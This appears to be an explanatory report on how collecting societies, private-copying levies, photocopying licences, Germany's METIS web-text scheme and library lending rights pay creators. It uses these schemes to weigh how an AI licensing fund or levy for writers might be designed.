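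Songs also earn money abroad. When a German station plays a British song, the German society GEMA collects the fee, applies its own distribution rule and sends the money to PRS, which pays the songwriter. Both societies can deduct a share. GEMA reports costs of 14.1 percent for 2025, so at that average rate €100 from a German station becomes about €86 before PRS deducts anything. Foreign authorities can also tax the payments, and they took about £10 million in 2025, according to PRS's accounts.

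PRS received £367 million in these transfers from abroad in 2025, about 30 percent of its revenue. Music Business Worldwide's *The UK’s PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters* reports that 28 percent of the £367 million came from North America.

### How much money there is, and who gets it

The large societies collect a lot and keep fairly little of it:

| Society | Collected in 2025 | Distributed or available to distribute | Overhead |
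|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP | $1.945 billion | $1.759 billion | 10 percent |
| PRS for Music | £1.240 billion | £1.070 billion | 8.1 percent |
| GEMA | €1.34 billion | €1.15 billion | 14.1 percent |

The ASCAP figures come from Music Week's *ASCAP revenue collections up 6% in 2025*. PRS paid out 86 percent of what it collected, less than its overhead would suggest, but societies pay out some of each year's money the following year. In the year to June 2022, before an investment firm bought it, BMI reported collecting $1.573 billion and distributing $1.471 billion.

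ASCAP's domestic and foreign income both grew in 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* puts revenue at $1.471 billion from American performances and $474 million from abroad. ASCAP also reached a confidential settlement with American radio stations in 2025 that raised the headline rate they pay, according to Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement*.

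Collecting societies for all the arts took in about €15.5 billion worldwide in 2025, according to the annual count by CISAC, their international federation (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). That was 11.3 percent more than in 2024, but the rise would have been a little over 5 percent without the addition of a new member, the American society that collects mechanical royalties from streaming services.

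Music accounted for €12.59 billion of the €13.97 billion in collections that CISAC reported for 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. Film and television, visual art, drama and literature made up the remaining tenth.

The headline figures are totals and averages, which makes it harder to tell how concentrated the payments are. In December 2025, PRS paid £274.9 million, its largest monthly distribution ever, to about 51,500 members. It has more than 190,000 members, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry*, so nearly three-quarters of them received nothing and the median payment that month was zero. Many members probably have no song in regular use. The median for the whole year may be higher, since PRS pays different members at different times.

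The members PRS did pay in December received about £5,300 on average, but that figure includes publishers with large catalogues and acts such as Coldplay and Oasis. In 2025 PRS paid 4,541 songwriters and composers for the first time, and they shared £1.96 million, or about £430 each. For most of them, that amount won't have determined whether they could afford to write songs.

### Whether the money led to more or better music

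Nobody seems to have measured how performing-rights income affects the supply of songs. Measuring this would be difficult because the societies license almost every station and represent most professional songwriters, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Two well-known studies of music and copyright come closest.

The earlier finding about Italian opera comes from *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020), which compares Italian states that had similar traditions, and in many cases the same foreign ruler, but different copyright laws. The laws differed because of the timing of Napoleon's victories. Lombardy and Venetia came under French rule early enough to adopt France's copyright law in 1801. States that he conquered a few years later received a French legal code that did not include copyright.

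The states with copyright went on to produce significantly more new operas. Their quality also rose, measured both by immediate success and by how long they stayed in the repertoire. This is good evidence that creators respond when the law first lets them earn money from repeat performances.

The study provides less evidence about collecting societies. An opera composer dealt with a limited number of theatres, each of which might pay a substantial sum, so nobody had to pool thousands of small fees and divide them by formula. The study also compares having copyright with having none. A modern novelist already sells books under copyright, so an AI royalty would add to existing income, and its effect could be much smaller.

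In the second study, the economist Joel Waldfogel asked whether good new music became scarcer when the music industry lost income. Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy recordings from each other without paying, and revenue from recorded music fell by about a third over the next decade. Waldfogel built three measures of quality, because a count of releases wouldn't show how many were good.

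The first measure uses critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums. Waldfogel combined 88 lists covering more than 16,000 works, according to NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), and counted how many of the works came from each year. The other two measures use radio airplay and sales. People play old music less, so he had to separate a song's age from the quality of the year that produced it. In simplified form, his equation is

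log S(t, v) = a(t − v) + q(v) + error

where S(t, v) is the share of music played or sold in year t that first came out in year v, a is the effect of the music's age, and q is the quality of that year's output. For example, songs from 2003 were five years old in 2008, as songs from 1999 were in 2004. If the 2003 songs had a larger share of airplay at that age, the equation would rate 2003 as the better year.

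None of the measures fell after Napster. The critics' index, which had been declining in the late 1990s, levelled off, while the airplay and sales indices rose sharply. In VoxEU, Waldfogel suggests that technology cut revenue but also made music cheaper to record, promote and distribute. Independent labels, which could now operate on small budgets, accounted for a growing share of successful albums.

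Waldfogel later extended the argument to other media in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*. Nobody can reliably predict which new work will be good, so when costs fall and more people try, the best results should improve.

These findings cast serious doubt on the assumption that less income means less good work. But they can't show whether music would have been even better if revenue hadn't fallen. Waldfogel also warns that they may not apply where creation remains expensive. That warning seems right for reporting and long books, whose main cost is the writer's time.

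The collapse in income is also the wrong evidence for judging collecting societies, because Napster hurt record sales but radio stations still needed their ASCAP licences. Songwriters kept earning from performances throughout the period Waldfogel studied. That income may have helped keep good music coming, or it may have made no difference, and his data can't be used to determine which.

A society can also pay for new work deliberately. PRS is the main funder of the PRS Foundation, a charity that has given more than £53 million to over 9,500 new music projects in 25 years, or about £5,600 per project. Seven of the last eight winners of the Mercury Prize, a leading British award for albums, had received its support. This doesn't prove that the grants helped the winners succeed, because the foundation picks musicians who already look promising. PRS gave the foundation £2.7 million in 2025,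 about 0.25% of what it distributed in royalties. It pays those royalties on whatever people play, and old songs count for as much per minute as new ones.

### Whether the model carries over to AI

Advocates of AI licensing often cite music. Gervais and Finlay use radio and streaming to illustrate how collecting societies can license huge numbers of works, and note that many societies now track digital use. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, replies that an AI licence would lack this tracking.

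His argument in ProMarket starts with how ASCAP saves money. ASCAP doesn't write a cheque until a member has earned $100, or make a direct deposit for less than $1, and it can apply those limits because it has data on what gets played. Members whose songs hardly anyone plays receive nothing, and the money goes to the others. No comparable data exists for a language model. Training on a novel slightly changes the model's internal numbers, as does training on each of billions of other passages, and nobody can reliably trace how much the novel contributed to a given answer.

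Sag imagines a "Large Language Model Rights Association" that tries to copy ASCAP. He argues that without usage data, it could do no better than divide its money equally among everyone with a potential claim, including anyone who ever wrote a social media post. A fund of $1 billion split among 500 million people would give each of them $2, before deducting the cost of finding them. Sag compares the scheme to a tax and expects that only large owners, who already have their own deals, would ever be paid.

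Collecting societies have never had a complete count of who heard which songs. PRS paid out half of the BBC's money according to the number of people who could have tuned in. Its time bands assign the same audience to every song played between 7 am and noon. PPL requires full reports of what a station plays only above a revenue threshold of £5.87 million (Radiocentre, *PPL*, 2025). Songwriters have accepted rough proxies for decades because an exact count would cost more than it was worth.

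This answers Sag only in part. A music proxy stands in for something a society could measure if it spent the money. It could log every song on a small station for a month and use the results to correct its estimates. There is no equivalent check on a novel's contribution to a model, so a writer who thought the formula unfair couldn't show that it was wrong. The Welsh musicians' revolt suggests how bitter such arguments can get even when everyone knows which songs the station played.

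Sag also estimates how much training data a model would lack if a licence covered only professional writing. He and Peter Yu calculate that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. This figure exaggerates the shortfall, because one newspaper produces only a small part of all professional writing.

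Instead of measuring influence or dividing the money equally, a fund could exclude social media posts and pay for published work by readership or some other countable quantity. Sag's comparison with a tax would then be fair, since the payments would no longer track what the AI company got from each work. That may not matter for sustaining new writing, because even a formula that tracked influence perfectly would pay for old text, much of it by people who have stopped writing.

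The comparison with music works much better for retrieval than for training, because an AI company can log each article its chatbot fetches, just as a streaming service logs each play. Sag himself sees a case for licensing retrieval, because chatbots' answers sometimes quote or closely paraphrase the source. A collecting society could use those logs to pay publishers, though if its payouts resembled PRS's, most members would receive little or nothing in a given month.

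## Private copying levies

Collecting societies can't ask millions of households to report what they copy, as they can with radio stations. Germany introduced the first levy to address this in 1965. Its law let people record music at home and required makers of tape recorders to pay a charge on each machine into a fund for rightsholders. CISAC now counts 51 such schemes, 31 of them in Europe, and most of the money comes from phones and computers.

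### The German bargain

When tape recorders reached German shops in the early 1950s, the music collecting society GEMA tried to sell each owner a licence for 10 marks a year, later 12. Germany's Federal Supreme Court backed GEMA's legal claim in 1955. The law allowed copying for personal use, but the judges thought lawmakers had meant musicians copying out sheet music by hand. The ruling made little practical difference, since by the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million recorders and only some 5,000 owners had a licence. This account comes from Bernt Hugenholtz's chapter in Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012).

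GEMA then asked the courts to require manufacturers to ensure that it received buyers' names. The judges refused in 1964 because the constitution protects the privacy of the home, but suggested that manufacturers could make a one-off payment for each machine instead. Parliament took up the idea the following year and capped the payment at 5 percent of the factory price. The levy raised about 4 million marks in its first year, nearly 70 times what 5,000 licences at 12 marks would have brought in.

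Rightsholders gave up an unenforceable right to refuse copying in exchange for money from a few companies that were easy to find. Buyers who never copied music paid too. Uher, a manufacturer, complained that the scheme treated machines alike whether or not people used them to record protected works. The Constitutional Court dismissed its case in 1971, reasoning that manufacturers passed the charge on to their customers.

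### How to price a phone

In principle, the levy on a device should equal the number of copies an average owner makes on it multiplied by the income rightsholders lose from each copy. The Netherlands publishes enough detail to check how closely its levies follow this formula. Rightsholders and device companies negotiate the Dutch rates in a foundation called SONT.

SONT (2018) used a survey of what people stored on their devices and where they got it to set its 2018 rates. It counted paid downloads, recordings of broadcasts and copies that people made from borrowed originals. It excluded files from torrent sites and people's own photos and videos. It also excluded games, because the private copying exception doesn't cover software. Because people also kept copies in the cloud, SONT added an amount to the rates for the phones, tablets and computers they used to access those copies.

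SONT's decision gives no figure for the second half of the multiplication, the loss from a single copy. SONT instead started from the previous rates and adjusted them for changes in copying, court rulings and inflation. It also kept them low relative to device prices, to discourage evasion, and looked at what other European countries collected. The resulting rates are negotiated prices that take account of evidence about copying.

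French negotiators have argued more openly about what a copy is worth. In early 2026, members of the Commission copie privée (2026), the public body that sets French rates, discussed the reference prices rightsholders had used. These included the price of vinyl records, which cost about twice as much as CDs because they are expensive to press, although the profit margins are similar. Including vinyl can therefore raise the estimated loss even if no one copies more music.

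The Dutch levy on a new smartphone in 2026 is €5.70, according to SONT (2025). The importer pays it, whatever the phone costs, and normally passes it on to the buyer. In 2018 SONT set aside 8 percent for legal costs and discounts to companies that paid as agreed. If the same share were set aside today, €5.24 of the levy would remain for everyone with rights in music, films, text and pictures. That would compensate them for about 52 copies that each cost them 10 cents, or for 524 copies that each cost them 1 cent.

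The rate for the same kind of device has moved a lot:

| Period | Dutch levy on a smartphone | What lay behind the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | €3.50 | A 30 percent cut to all rates, partly because of an EU court ruling |
| 2018–2020 | €4.70 | More copying on phones, cloud storage and inflation |
| 2021–2022 | €7.30 | A new survey of how people used their devices |
| 2023–2024 | €5.30 | A Dutch court ruling that excluded offline copies from streaming services |
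| 2025–2026 | €5.70 | A decision by SONT's chair after the parties failed to agree, then a freeze |

The Dutch official gazette Staatsblad (2014) records the first levy cut, which followed a ruling that levies can't compensate for copies from illegal sources. Court rulings on levies have therefore affected phone prices at least as much as consumers have.

### Compensation for harm, and refunds for businesses

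A 2001 EU directive lets member states allow private copying if rightsholders receive "fair compensation". In the 2010 Padawan case, the EU's highest court ruled that countries must base this compensation on the harm the exception causes authors. It also required a link between the levy and the presumed use of a device for private copying. A country therefore can't apply the levy to devices that businesses buy purely for work, and it needs a way to exempt or refund those buyers.

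Proving that a device is purely for work can be difficult. SONT found that 82 percent of employers who supplied smartphones allowed private use, and that just over half of business smartphones held works covered by the levy. The Dutch collecting body may therefore ask a company for extra evidence, such as an agreement forbidding private use. German law charges manufacturers and importers even when the final buyer is a business, unless they can show that the device is clearly meant for uses other than private copying and that any such copying would be minimal. The Commission copie privée (2026) discussed that rule in connection with Bluechip, an EU court case from January 2026.

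The idea of harm is harder to apply than the court's formula suggests. In *Copyright Levies*, the economist Joost Poort (2013) points out that people may pay more for something they can copy. If a buyer values being able to play an album in the car at €2, the record company can add some of that to the price. Similarly, Stan Liebowitz found in 1985 that photocopying hadn't hurt academic journal publishers, because they charged libraries more for copies that many people would use.

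This argument works best for copies that stay with the buyer. It is weaker when people copy for friends, because the seller can't tell how many friends each buyer has. Poort concludes that some harm is likely in that case, but he found no empirical tests of the overall effect on profits. In the surveys, people report how many copies they make and what they would otherwise have bought, but their answers don't show how much the ability to copy adds to the price of the original.

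He also identifies a problem in the harm test. People would copy at home whether or not the law allowed it, which is why Germany gave up on licensing them. The exception may therefore cause almost no harm, and a court that applied Padawan literally could leave rightsholders with nothing. In practice, the test has mainly let payers exclude categories of copies from the calculation.

In April 2026 the EU court ruled that private copying levies don't cover songs and films that subscribers save in apps such as Spotify and Netflix to play offline, as Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying* (2026) explains. The ruling excluded a large category of files that HP, Dell and other manufacturers had objected to paying for. The service makes these files, encrypts them and can delete them when the subscription ends, so the user has access to a work but doesn't control a copy. Rightsholders have also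 licensed the service and can negotiate payment for offline plays. The same reasoning may threaten levies on television set-top boxes whose recordings customers can't move or keep.

### What levies raise

Levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to BIEM's announcement of the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026). Europe accounts for the vast majority. The most recent separate figure for Europe is €1.019 billion in 2018, out of €1.046 billion worldwide. Writers, composers and other authors received €367 million of that, about 35 percent, and the rest went to other rightsholders, such as performers and producers.

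CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) finds that levy revenue has been roughly flat in euros since 2017, so it has fallen after inflation. Each person in a household full of devices pays about €3.19 a year. CISAC and its partners, which represent the recipients, present this low cost as a strength. It does help politically, but it also limits what the levies can fund.

French societies must spend a quarter of their levy income on cultural projects. An official review published by France's Ministère de la Culture puts that quarter at about €75 million a year, which implies a total of roughly €300 million. According to the Commission copie privée (2025), the country's highest administrative court has suggested that the rates are becoming outdated because they no longer match what people copy. In Germany, several societies divide the proceeds. GEMA's share fell from €56.8 million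 in 2024 to €50.6 million in 2025 (*Geschäftsbericht 2025*). VG WORT, the German society for writers and publishers, recorded €60.5 million for the copying of text, down from €65.4 million. The Dutch scheme is much smaller, and SONT expected its 2021 rates to bring in €44.6 million a year.

Litigation makes the income irregular. Lawsuits held down German collections in 2015, and settlements pushed the worldwide total to a peak in 2016. In the Dutch dispute over offline streaming, an appeal court ruled in 2022, but the EU court did not rule until 2026. SONT left its 2026 rates unchanged partly because it was still waiting for that judgment. Late payments can still compensate a songwriter for old work, but it is harder for her to plan a new album around them.

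Administration takes a modest share once the money arrives, at least at the one French society whose accounts show each step. CFC (2025) handles the part that belongs to newspapers and magazines:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received from the central collector in 2024 | €2,822,205 |
| Set aside for cultural projects (25 percent) | −€705,551 |
| CFC's management costs (3 percent of the remainder) | −€63,500 |
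| Reserve | −€51,329 |
| Money returned from an earlier reserve | +€40,797 |
| Available to press publishers in 2025 | €2,042,622 |

The central collector had already deducted its own costs, so the full overhead is higher than 3 percent. All of France's press publishers have to share the rest. If they spent it all on reporting, they could employ about 40 journalists at €50,000 each.

### How the base can vanish

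The American levy raises little money because the law describes its target too narrowly. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a charge of 2 or 3 percent on equipment and blank media designed mainly for making digital copies of music. CD burners inside computers were exempt because computers have many other uses. Most MP3 players were also exempt because they counted as computer accessories, as were blank CDs not sold specifically for music. The levy raised €2.3 million in 2011, according to Poort, or less than a cent per American.

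Canada's levy covered blank audio media, and a 2004 court decision stopped it from being extended to devices with built-in memory. It raised about €12 million in 2010, or about €0.36 per person, the latest figures Poort gives. People have largely stopped buying blank discs since then. In the Netherlands, SONT forecast sales of 18.8 million recordable CDs for 2015 but only 1.7 million for 2018, and then dropped the levy on them. Dutch rightsholders could collect levies on phones instead, but Canadian rightsholders had no comparable replacement.

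German legislators worded their 1965 levy better, applying it to equipment "suitable for making such reproductions", so it could extend to cassette and video recorders as they appeared. Japan has a working scheme but hasn't updated its list of devices, and its revenue has fallen sharply. CISAC estimates that adding smartphones, tablets and computers to the list could bring in up to €212.7 million a year.

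However flexibly a levy law is worded, the levy raises less money when people stop making the copies it compensates for. A German-style law can extend from tapes to phones, but after the 2026 judgment it can't cover songs saved offline on Spotify, because legally nobody has made a private copy. Streaming licences may replace the lost income and could be a better deal for musicians.

Finland had a levy too, but replaced it with compensation from the state budget. This funding doesn't depend on technology, but in 2024 the government halved the annual amount to €5.5 million, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025).

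### Whether levies sustain creative work

According to the Ministère de la Culture's review, half of the authors and performers who received a payment in 2020 got less than €80, while the average was €600. A few people must therefore have received far more than the rest, as one would expect when societies divide the money largely by what people already listen to and watch.

The same review found that levies made up more than 40 percent of the royalties that a majority of authors and performers received. But 40 percent of a small royalty income is still small, so this is weak evidence that they depended on levies. Someone who gets €80 from the levy and €100 from other royalties may have earned nearly all the rest of their income from concerts or a day job. The payment probably pleased most recipients without changing how much they wrote or performed.

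French law requires societies to spend the cultural share on creation, live performance and training for artists, which gives it a better chance of producing new work. The levy provides €75 million of the €100 million to €120 million they spend on such projects each year, through more than 10,000 grants. The average grant is therefore below €12,000, but that could still pay for a few months' work or keep a small festival going. More than 20 countries have laws that direct some levy money to social or cultural purposes, though these can include artists' pensions as well as new work.

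These figures don't measure how many works exist only because of a grant. A festival may replace its own money with the society's, and a playwright who wins a grant might have finished the play anyway. An evaluator could estimate the effect of grants by comparing what applicants who narrowly won support and those who narrowly missed it produced over the next few years. Societies should already have the application records. Until someone does this, the case for cultural funds is that they pay people before the work exists, which the ordinary distribution doesn't.

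### Choosing a base for an AI levy

With a levy, AI companies and writers would not have to trace how much a model learned from each book. The law could also direct the money to writers. The Amsterdam law professor Elena Izyumenko argues that payments for AI training under current EU rules often end up with publishers and record companies, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. But a legislature would have to decide what to charge, and the history of levies on blank discs is a reason to choose carefully.

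A charge on each AI model would be the easiest to avoid. A developer could replace ten models with one, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a slightly altered version counted as a new model. Basing the charge on a model's size would repeat the American mistake by tying the levy to a technical feature that engineers are trying to reduce.

A levy on computing power looks more promising because a public body could collect it cheaply from the few companies that make the most advanced chips. But weather forecasters and drug researchers use the same chips, and they would have a good claim to refunds. A developer could also train its models in a country without the levy and sell access to them everywhere.

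A monthly charge on subscriptions would solve that problem because it would apply where the customers live. But it would miss free chatbots funded by advertising and AI features built into search engines or office software. If companies stopped selling AI as a separate product, subscriptions could dwindle as blank CD sales did, leaving little to charge.

A levy set as a percentage of the revenue that companies earn from AI services in a country would probably last longest. British radio stations, for example, have paid PRS the same percentages for 20 years. A percentage also keeps up with inflation better than a fixed sum per phone. The law would still need a rule for dividing the price of a bundle between AI and everything else. It would also have to cover companies that run freely downloadable models, because the developers of those models may earn nothing from them. If competition made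 AI very cheap, the levy would raise less money even while AI kept taking work from writers.

A levy's legal purpose matters as much as its base. A European levy that compensates rightsholders for copying would probably face the harm test, along with refund claims and years of litigation over which copies count. Poort discusses another justification, which treats a levy as a tax that supports creative work because everyone benefits from that work. A proposed European AI fund of this kind could spend all its money on new writing without estimating the harm from any copy, but a later government could cut it as easily as Finland's did.

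## Payments to writers for photocopying, web reading and library loans

Collective schemes already pay writers when schools photocopy their books, when people read their articles online and when libraries lend their novels. An AI fund for writers would require many of the same decisions about who pays, how to divide the money and how much publishers should get.

### Photocopying in Britain

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells blanket licences to British schools, universities, public bodies and businesses. It invoiced £108.9 million in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Transparency Report* (2025). Businesses accounted for £37.5 million of that, universities for £22.3 million and schools for £20.4 million.

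British law gives schools and universities a strong reason to buy a licence. They may copy up to 5 percent of a work each year for teaching without permission, but not if a licence for that copying is available from the CLA or another body.

The CLA doesn't pay writers itself. It deducts its costs, which came to 12.5 percent of fees, and passes most of the rest to societies for writers, publishers and visual artists. In 2024/25 the publishers' society received £47.8 million and the writers' society, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), received £30.9 million. ALCS normally keeps 10 percent, but good investment returns let it refund part of that, so it kept only 6 percent. Of every £100 that licensees paid, roughly £27 therefore reached writers through ALCS. (This is approximate, because some of the money came from earlier years' fees, and many foreign writers get their share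 through societies in their own countries.)

ALCS also collects money from abroad and from broadcasts. Its *Annual Transparency Report* (2025) shows that it took in £45.2 million in 2024/25 and paid out a record £47.5 million. Just over a quarter of its income came from television, radio and other audiovisual uses, so a good part of the total goes to scriptwriters. ALCS now has more than 130,000 members and says its latest yearly payout was £46 million.

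Most members get paid once a year, in March. The March 2025 payment was more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers, as ALCS's *Review of the Year 2024-2025* (2025) records, or about £315 each. The average hides a wide spread. ALCS's *September 2026 distribution* (2026) gives the range for the smaller autumn payment, when 31,569 members shared £12.4 million:

| Payment | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
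| £10 to £100 | 60.6 percent |
| £100 to £1,000 | 31.7 percent |
| £1,000 to £10,000 | 6.7 percent |
| Over £10,000 | 0.4 percent |

The roughly 19,000 people in the lowest band could together have received at most about 15 percent of the money, while the 126 or so in the highest band received at least 10 percent.

Fame doesn't guarantee a large payment, because much of the money depends on what schools and offices copy. ALCS discloses roughly what its directors receive as members, and in 2024/25 the novelist Joanne Harris, who wrote *Chocolat*, received between £100 and £1,000. A less famous writer whose textbook is used in classrooms across the country could easily earn more.

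For magazine and journal articles, ALCS pays only freelancers who submit a claim, and the current scheme covers articles published since January 2025, according to ALCS's *Articles*. The scheme excludes newspaper articles and anything published under an open-access licence.

### Paying for web texts in Germany

In Germany, a single society, VG WORT, represents both writers and publishers. In 2025 it paid out €158.1 million to about 142,500 recipients, an average of €1,109. Its overhead was 9 percent of its domestic income. Much of the money comes from device levies. The largest sum paid out that year, €49.1 million, went through METIS, VG WORT's scheme for texts on the internet.

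To take part, a writer or publisher puts an invisible marker in a web page. The marker counts visits over a calendar year, and VG WORT treats the count as a sign of how likely readers are to print or save the text (VG WORT's *METIS für Verlage*). A text has generally needed at least 1,800 characters and 1,500 visits to qualify, or 750 visits if it is longer than 10,000 characters. The payment per text changes every year with the money available and the number of qualifying texts. In recent years, authors have typically earned a few tens of euros for each.

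METIS paid €39.3 million to 47,713 authors in 2025, an average of €823 each. At an illustrative rate of €30 per text, a writer would need about 27 qualifying texts to earn that much. Participants had marked 38.9 million texts, which received 37.4 billion visits, an average of 961 each. That is well below the usual threshold for payment, so most marked texts probably earned nothing.

A text with a million visits earns little or nothing more than one with 1,500. METIS payments therefore depend less on traffic than advertising revenue does, and the scheme suits someone who writes many moderately popular articles better than someone with a single viral hit. But it treats old and new writing alike. A text can earn money every year in which it reaches the threshold, as VG WORT (2025) explained when it proposed a reform of the scheme. The author of a guide to filling in a tax form could be paid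 for years, while an investigation that took three months and had 700 readers would earn nothing.

News articles get most of their visits soon after publication, so much of the money may still go to recent work. VG WORT's annual report doesn't break down the payments by the age of the text, so the amount is unclear.

VG WORT's members adopted the reform in May 2025, and the *Verteilungsplan* (2025) applies it to payments from 2027. At least 80 percent of the METIS budget will still depend on counted visits, so the threshold could become a problem if AI summaries keep readers from clicking. An article whose visits drop by a fifth, from 1,800 to 1,440, loses its whole payment. The total wouldn't shrink, because the money comes from levies, but more of it would go to texts that people still visit directly.

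VG WORT's payments for scholarly books are a better model for rewarding new work. An academic registers a book soon after publication and receives a single payment for it, so next year's money goes to newer books. In 2025 the author's payment was €1,818 per book, enough to cover a few weeks' work. It was €1,100 the year before, so authors could not have relied on that amount. Recipients are often university staff, who already have salaries and need publications for their careers, so the money might do more for freelance writers.

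### Library loans

Parliament created Britain's Public Lending Right in 1979, after a long campaign by writers who argued that free library loans reduced their sales. The government funds the scheme, so neither libraries nor borrowers pay per loan. The British Library runs it and estimates national loans from a sample of library authorities. The fund has been about £6.6 million a year, less than in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation, and more than 20,000 people receive a payment in a typical year. The money goes to authors, illustrators, translators and other contributors, but not to publishers.

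No one can receive more than £6,600 a year. The rate per loan depends on the fund, on the number of loans and on this cap. In simplified form,

r = (F − 6,600K) / L

where r is the rate, F is the money available for authors, K is the number of authors who reach the cap, and L is the number of loans of everyone else's books. In an example with invented figures, F is £6 million, 200 authors reach the cap, their books account for 25 million loans, and other authors' books account for 40 million. The rate is then 11.7 pence. Without the cap, the same £6 million would cover all 65 million loans at 9.2 pence each. An author with 2,000 loans gets £234 with the cap and £185 without it.

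The actual rate per loan has recently been around 12 pence, so an author reaches the cap at about 55,000 loans. Without the cap, a thriller writer with a million loans would be due about £120,000. Because the fund is fixed, the rate rises when borrowing falls. It rose from about 11 pence to about 30 pence when the pandemic closed libraries.

The cap makes sense if the aim is to sustain writing, since a bestselling author is unlikely to write less without another £100,000. However, it only redistributes money within a fund and doesn't make the fund larger. ALCS has no such cap. If it had limited payments to £6,600 in September 2026, the roughly 126 members who received over £10,000 would have given up at least £430,000 in total, or about £14 for each of the other recipients. The total could be higher, because ALCS doesn't report how far above £10,000 the largest payments went.

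In Germany, the federal and state governments paid €14.1 million for library loans in 2025, and VG WORT received €9.1 million of it. VG WORT added some copying money and paid €7.9 million to 55,502 authors, or about €142 each. Publishers received another €3.8 million. (British writers also earn from loans abroad, and ALCS collected £680,000 for them in 2024/25.)

Relying on governments can also mean waiting a long time for payment. German universities give students online access to extracts from books, and the law entitles rightsholders to payment for this. VG WORT received nothing for these texts in 2024 or 2025 while it argued with the federal and state governments over the price. The two sides reached a deal in early 2026 that covers use since 2017, but finance ministers still had to approve it, and VG WORT doesn't expect the first money until 2027.

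### Who owns the publishers' share

Belgian law used to give publishers half of the money from photocopying levies. Hewlett-Packard challenged the system after Reprobel, the Belgian collecting society, asked it to pay €49.20 for each multifunction printer it sold. In November 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that a country could not give publishers part of this compensation unless the publishers had to ensure that authors benefited, at least indirectly. EU law required compensation for the harm that copying did to holders of the reproduction right, and it didn't list publishers among those holders.

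Martin Vogel, a German copyright lawyer and academic author, was already suing VG WORT over the same practice. The society had been giving publishers up to half of the money from his works. In April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour. It held that a society must pay the people whose rights earned the money, and that a publisher could not take a share just for publishing the work. VG WORT then asked publishers to return what they had received since 2012, which put some small presses under serious strain. Some authors waived their claims so that their publishers could keep the money.

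Publishers responded by lobbying for a change in the law. Germany first allowed authors to agree to share the money after publication. The EU's 2019 copyright directive then let member states give publishers a share by law, and Germany did so in 2021. German law now reserves at least two-thirds for authors, unless the collecting society sets a different split. VG WORT's payments in 2025 show how much the split varies:

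| Type of payment | To authors | To publishers | Authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts (METIS) | €39.3 million | €9.9 million | 80 percent |
| Library loans | €7.9 million | €3.8 million | 67 percent |
| Scholarly books | €17.5 million | €9.4 million | 65 percent |
| Scholarly articles | €6.5 million | €5.8 million | 53 percent |

British writers do worse, with a share of £39 in every £100 that the CLA passed to the writers' and publishers' societies in 2024/25. The Reprobel ruling didn't affect this split because British schools and businesses pay for permission to copy, not as compensation for copying that the law already allows.

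Publishers have a reasonable argument for a share. They pay for editing and printing and take the loss when a book fails, so a small press that loses this income may publish fewer books. But publishers can spend the money on anything. A legislature that wants an AI fund to support writers would do better to set the writers' share in law from the start than to leave it to a lawsuit decades later.

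Another German lawsuit challenges the use of royalties to fund new work. An academic author sued VG WORT over its grants for printing scholarly books and its payments to editors of collected volumes. A Munich appeal court ruled both practices unlawful in 2023, and in 2024 Germany's highest civil court referred the question of cultural funding to the EU court. VG WORT has stopped awarding new grants in the meantime. Authors can fairly object when money earned by their work pays for someone else's book, so any AI fund that makes grants should have explicit legal authority to do so.

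### What happened when Canadian schools stopped paying

Schools and universities in English-speaking Canada used to pay a society called Access Copyright for photocopying. Universities paid C$3.38 per student per year, plus 10 cents for each page in a printed course pack. In 2010 Access Copyright proposed a single fee of C$45 per student, which would also cover digital copies. Many universities went without the licence, and others signed for about C$26.

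In 2012 the law changed in the schools' favour. Parliament added education to the purposes for which Canada's fair dealing exception allows copying, provided the copying is fair. That July the Supreme Court also rejected a tribunal's reasoning for treating teachers' copies of short extracts for their classes as unfair. Schools and universities adopted guidelines that let staff copy up to 10 percent of a work, or a whole chapter or article. Outside Quebec, schools stopped paying at the start of 2013, and most universities eventually did too.

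Access Copyright sued York University in Toronto to make it pay. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a university could decline the licence even though a public tribunal had approved the price. If the university's staff copied too much, only the copyright owners could sue, because Access Copyright didn't own the rights. Owners would have to bring their own cases over extracts worth a few dollars each, an expense that collective licensing is supposed to avoid. The court declined to decide whether York's guidelines were fair.

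Access Copyright said that its revenue from education fell by nearly 90 percent between 2012 and 2017. In a 2015 study commissioned by Access Copyright, the accountancy firm PwC estimated the loss at about C$30 million a year. Access Copyright wrote in an annual report that royalties were a crucial income stream for writers and that for publishers they could mean "the difference between operating in the black or operating in the red". It has an interest in making the damage sound serious, but nobody disputes that most schools and universities stopped paying it.

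Quebec has its own society, Copibec, and most institutions there kept paying, although universities won lower rates. Britain's CLA says it received £134,835 from Copibec in 2024/25 and £60,473 from Access Copyright. Quebec has fewer than a quarter of Canada's people, so it sent Britain roughly eight times as much per resident as the rest of Canada. Transfers can vary widely from year to year, but the gap is striking because Quebec teaches mainly in French.

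The effect on writers is harder to establish. In a Writers' Union of Canada survey, average income from writing was C$9,380 in 2017, down 27 percent, or about C$3,500, in three years. The missing royalties can explain only part of that drop. Even if writers and artists had been due half of the C$30 million, and Access Copyright's roughly 12,000 creators had shared it equally, each would have lost C$1,250 a year. Most of the royalty loss also began in 2013, before the period the survey compares. Because people choose whether to answer such surveys, the two samples may also have differed.

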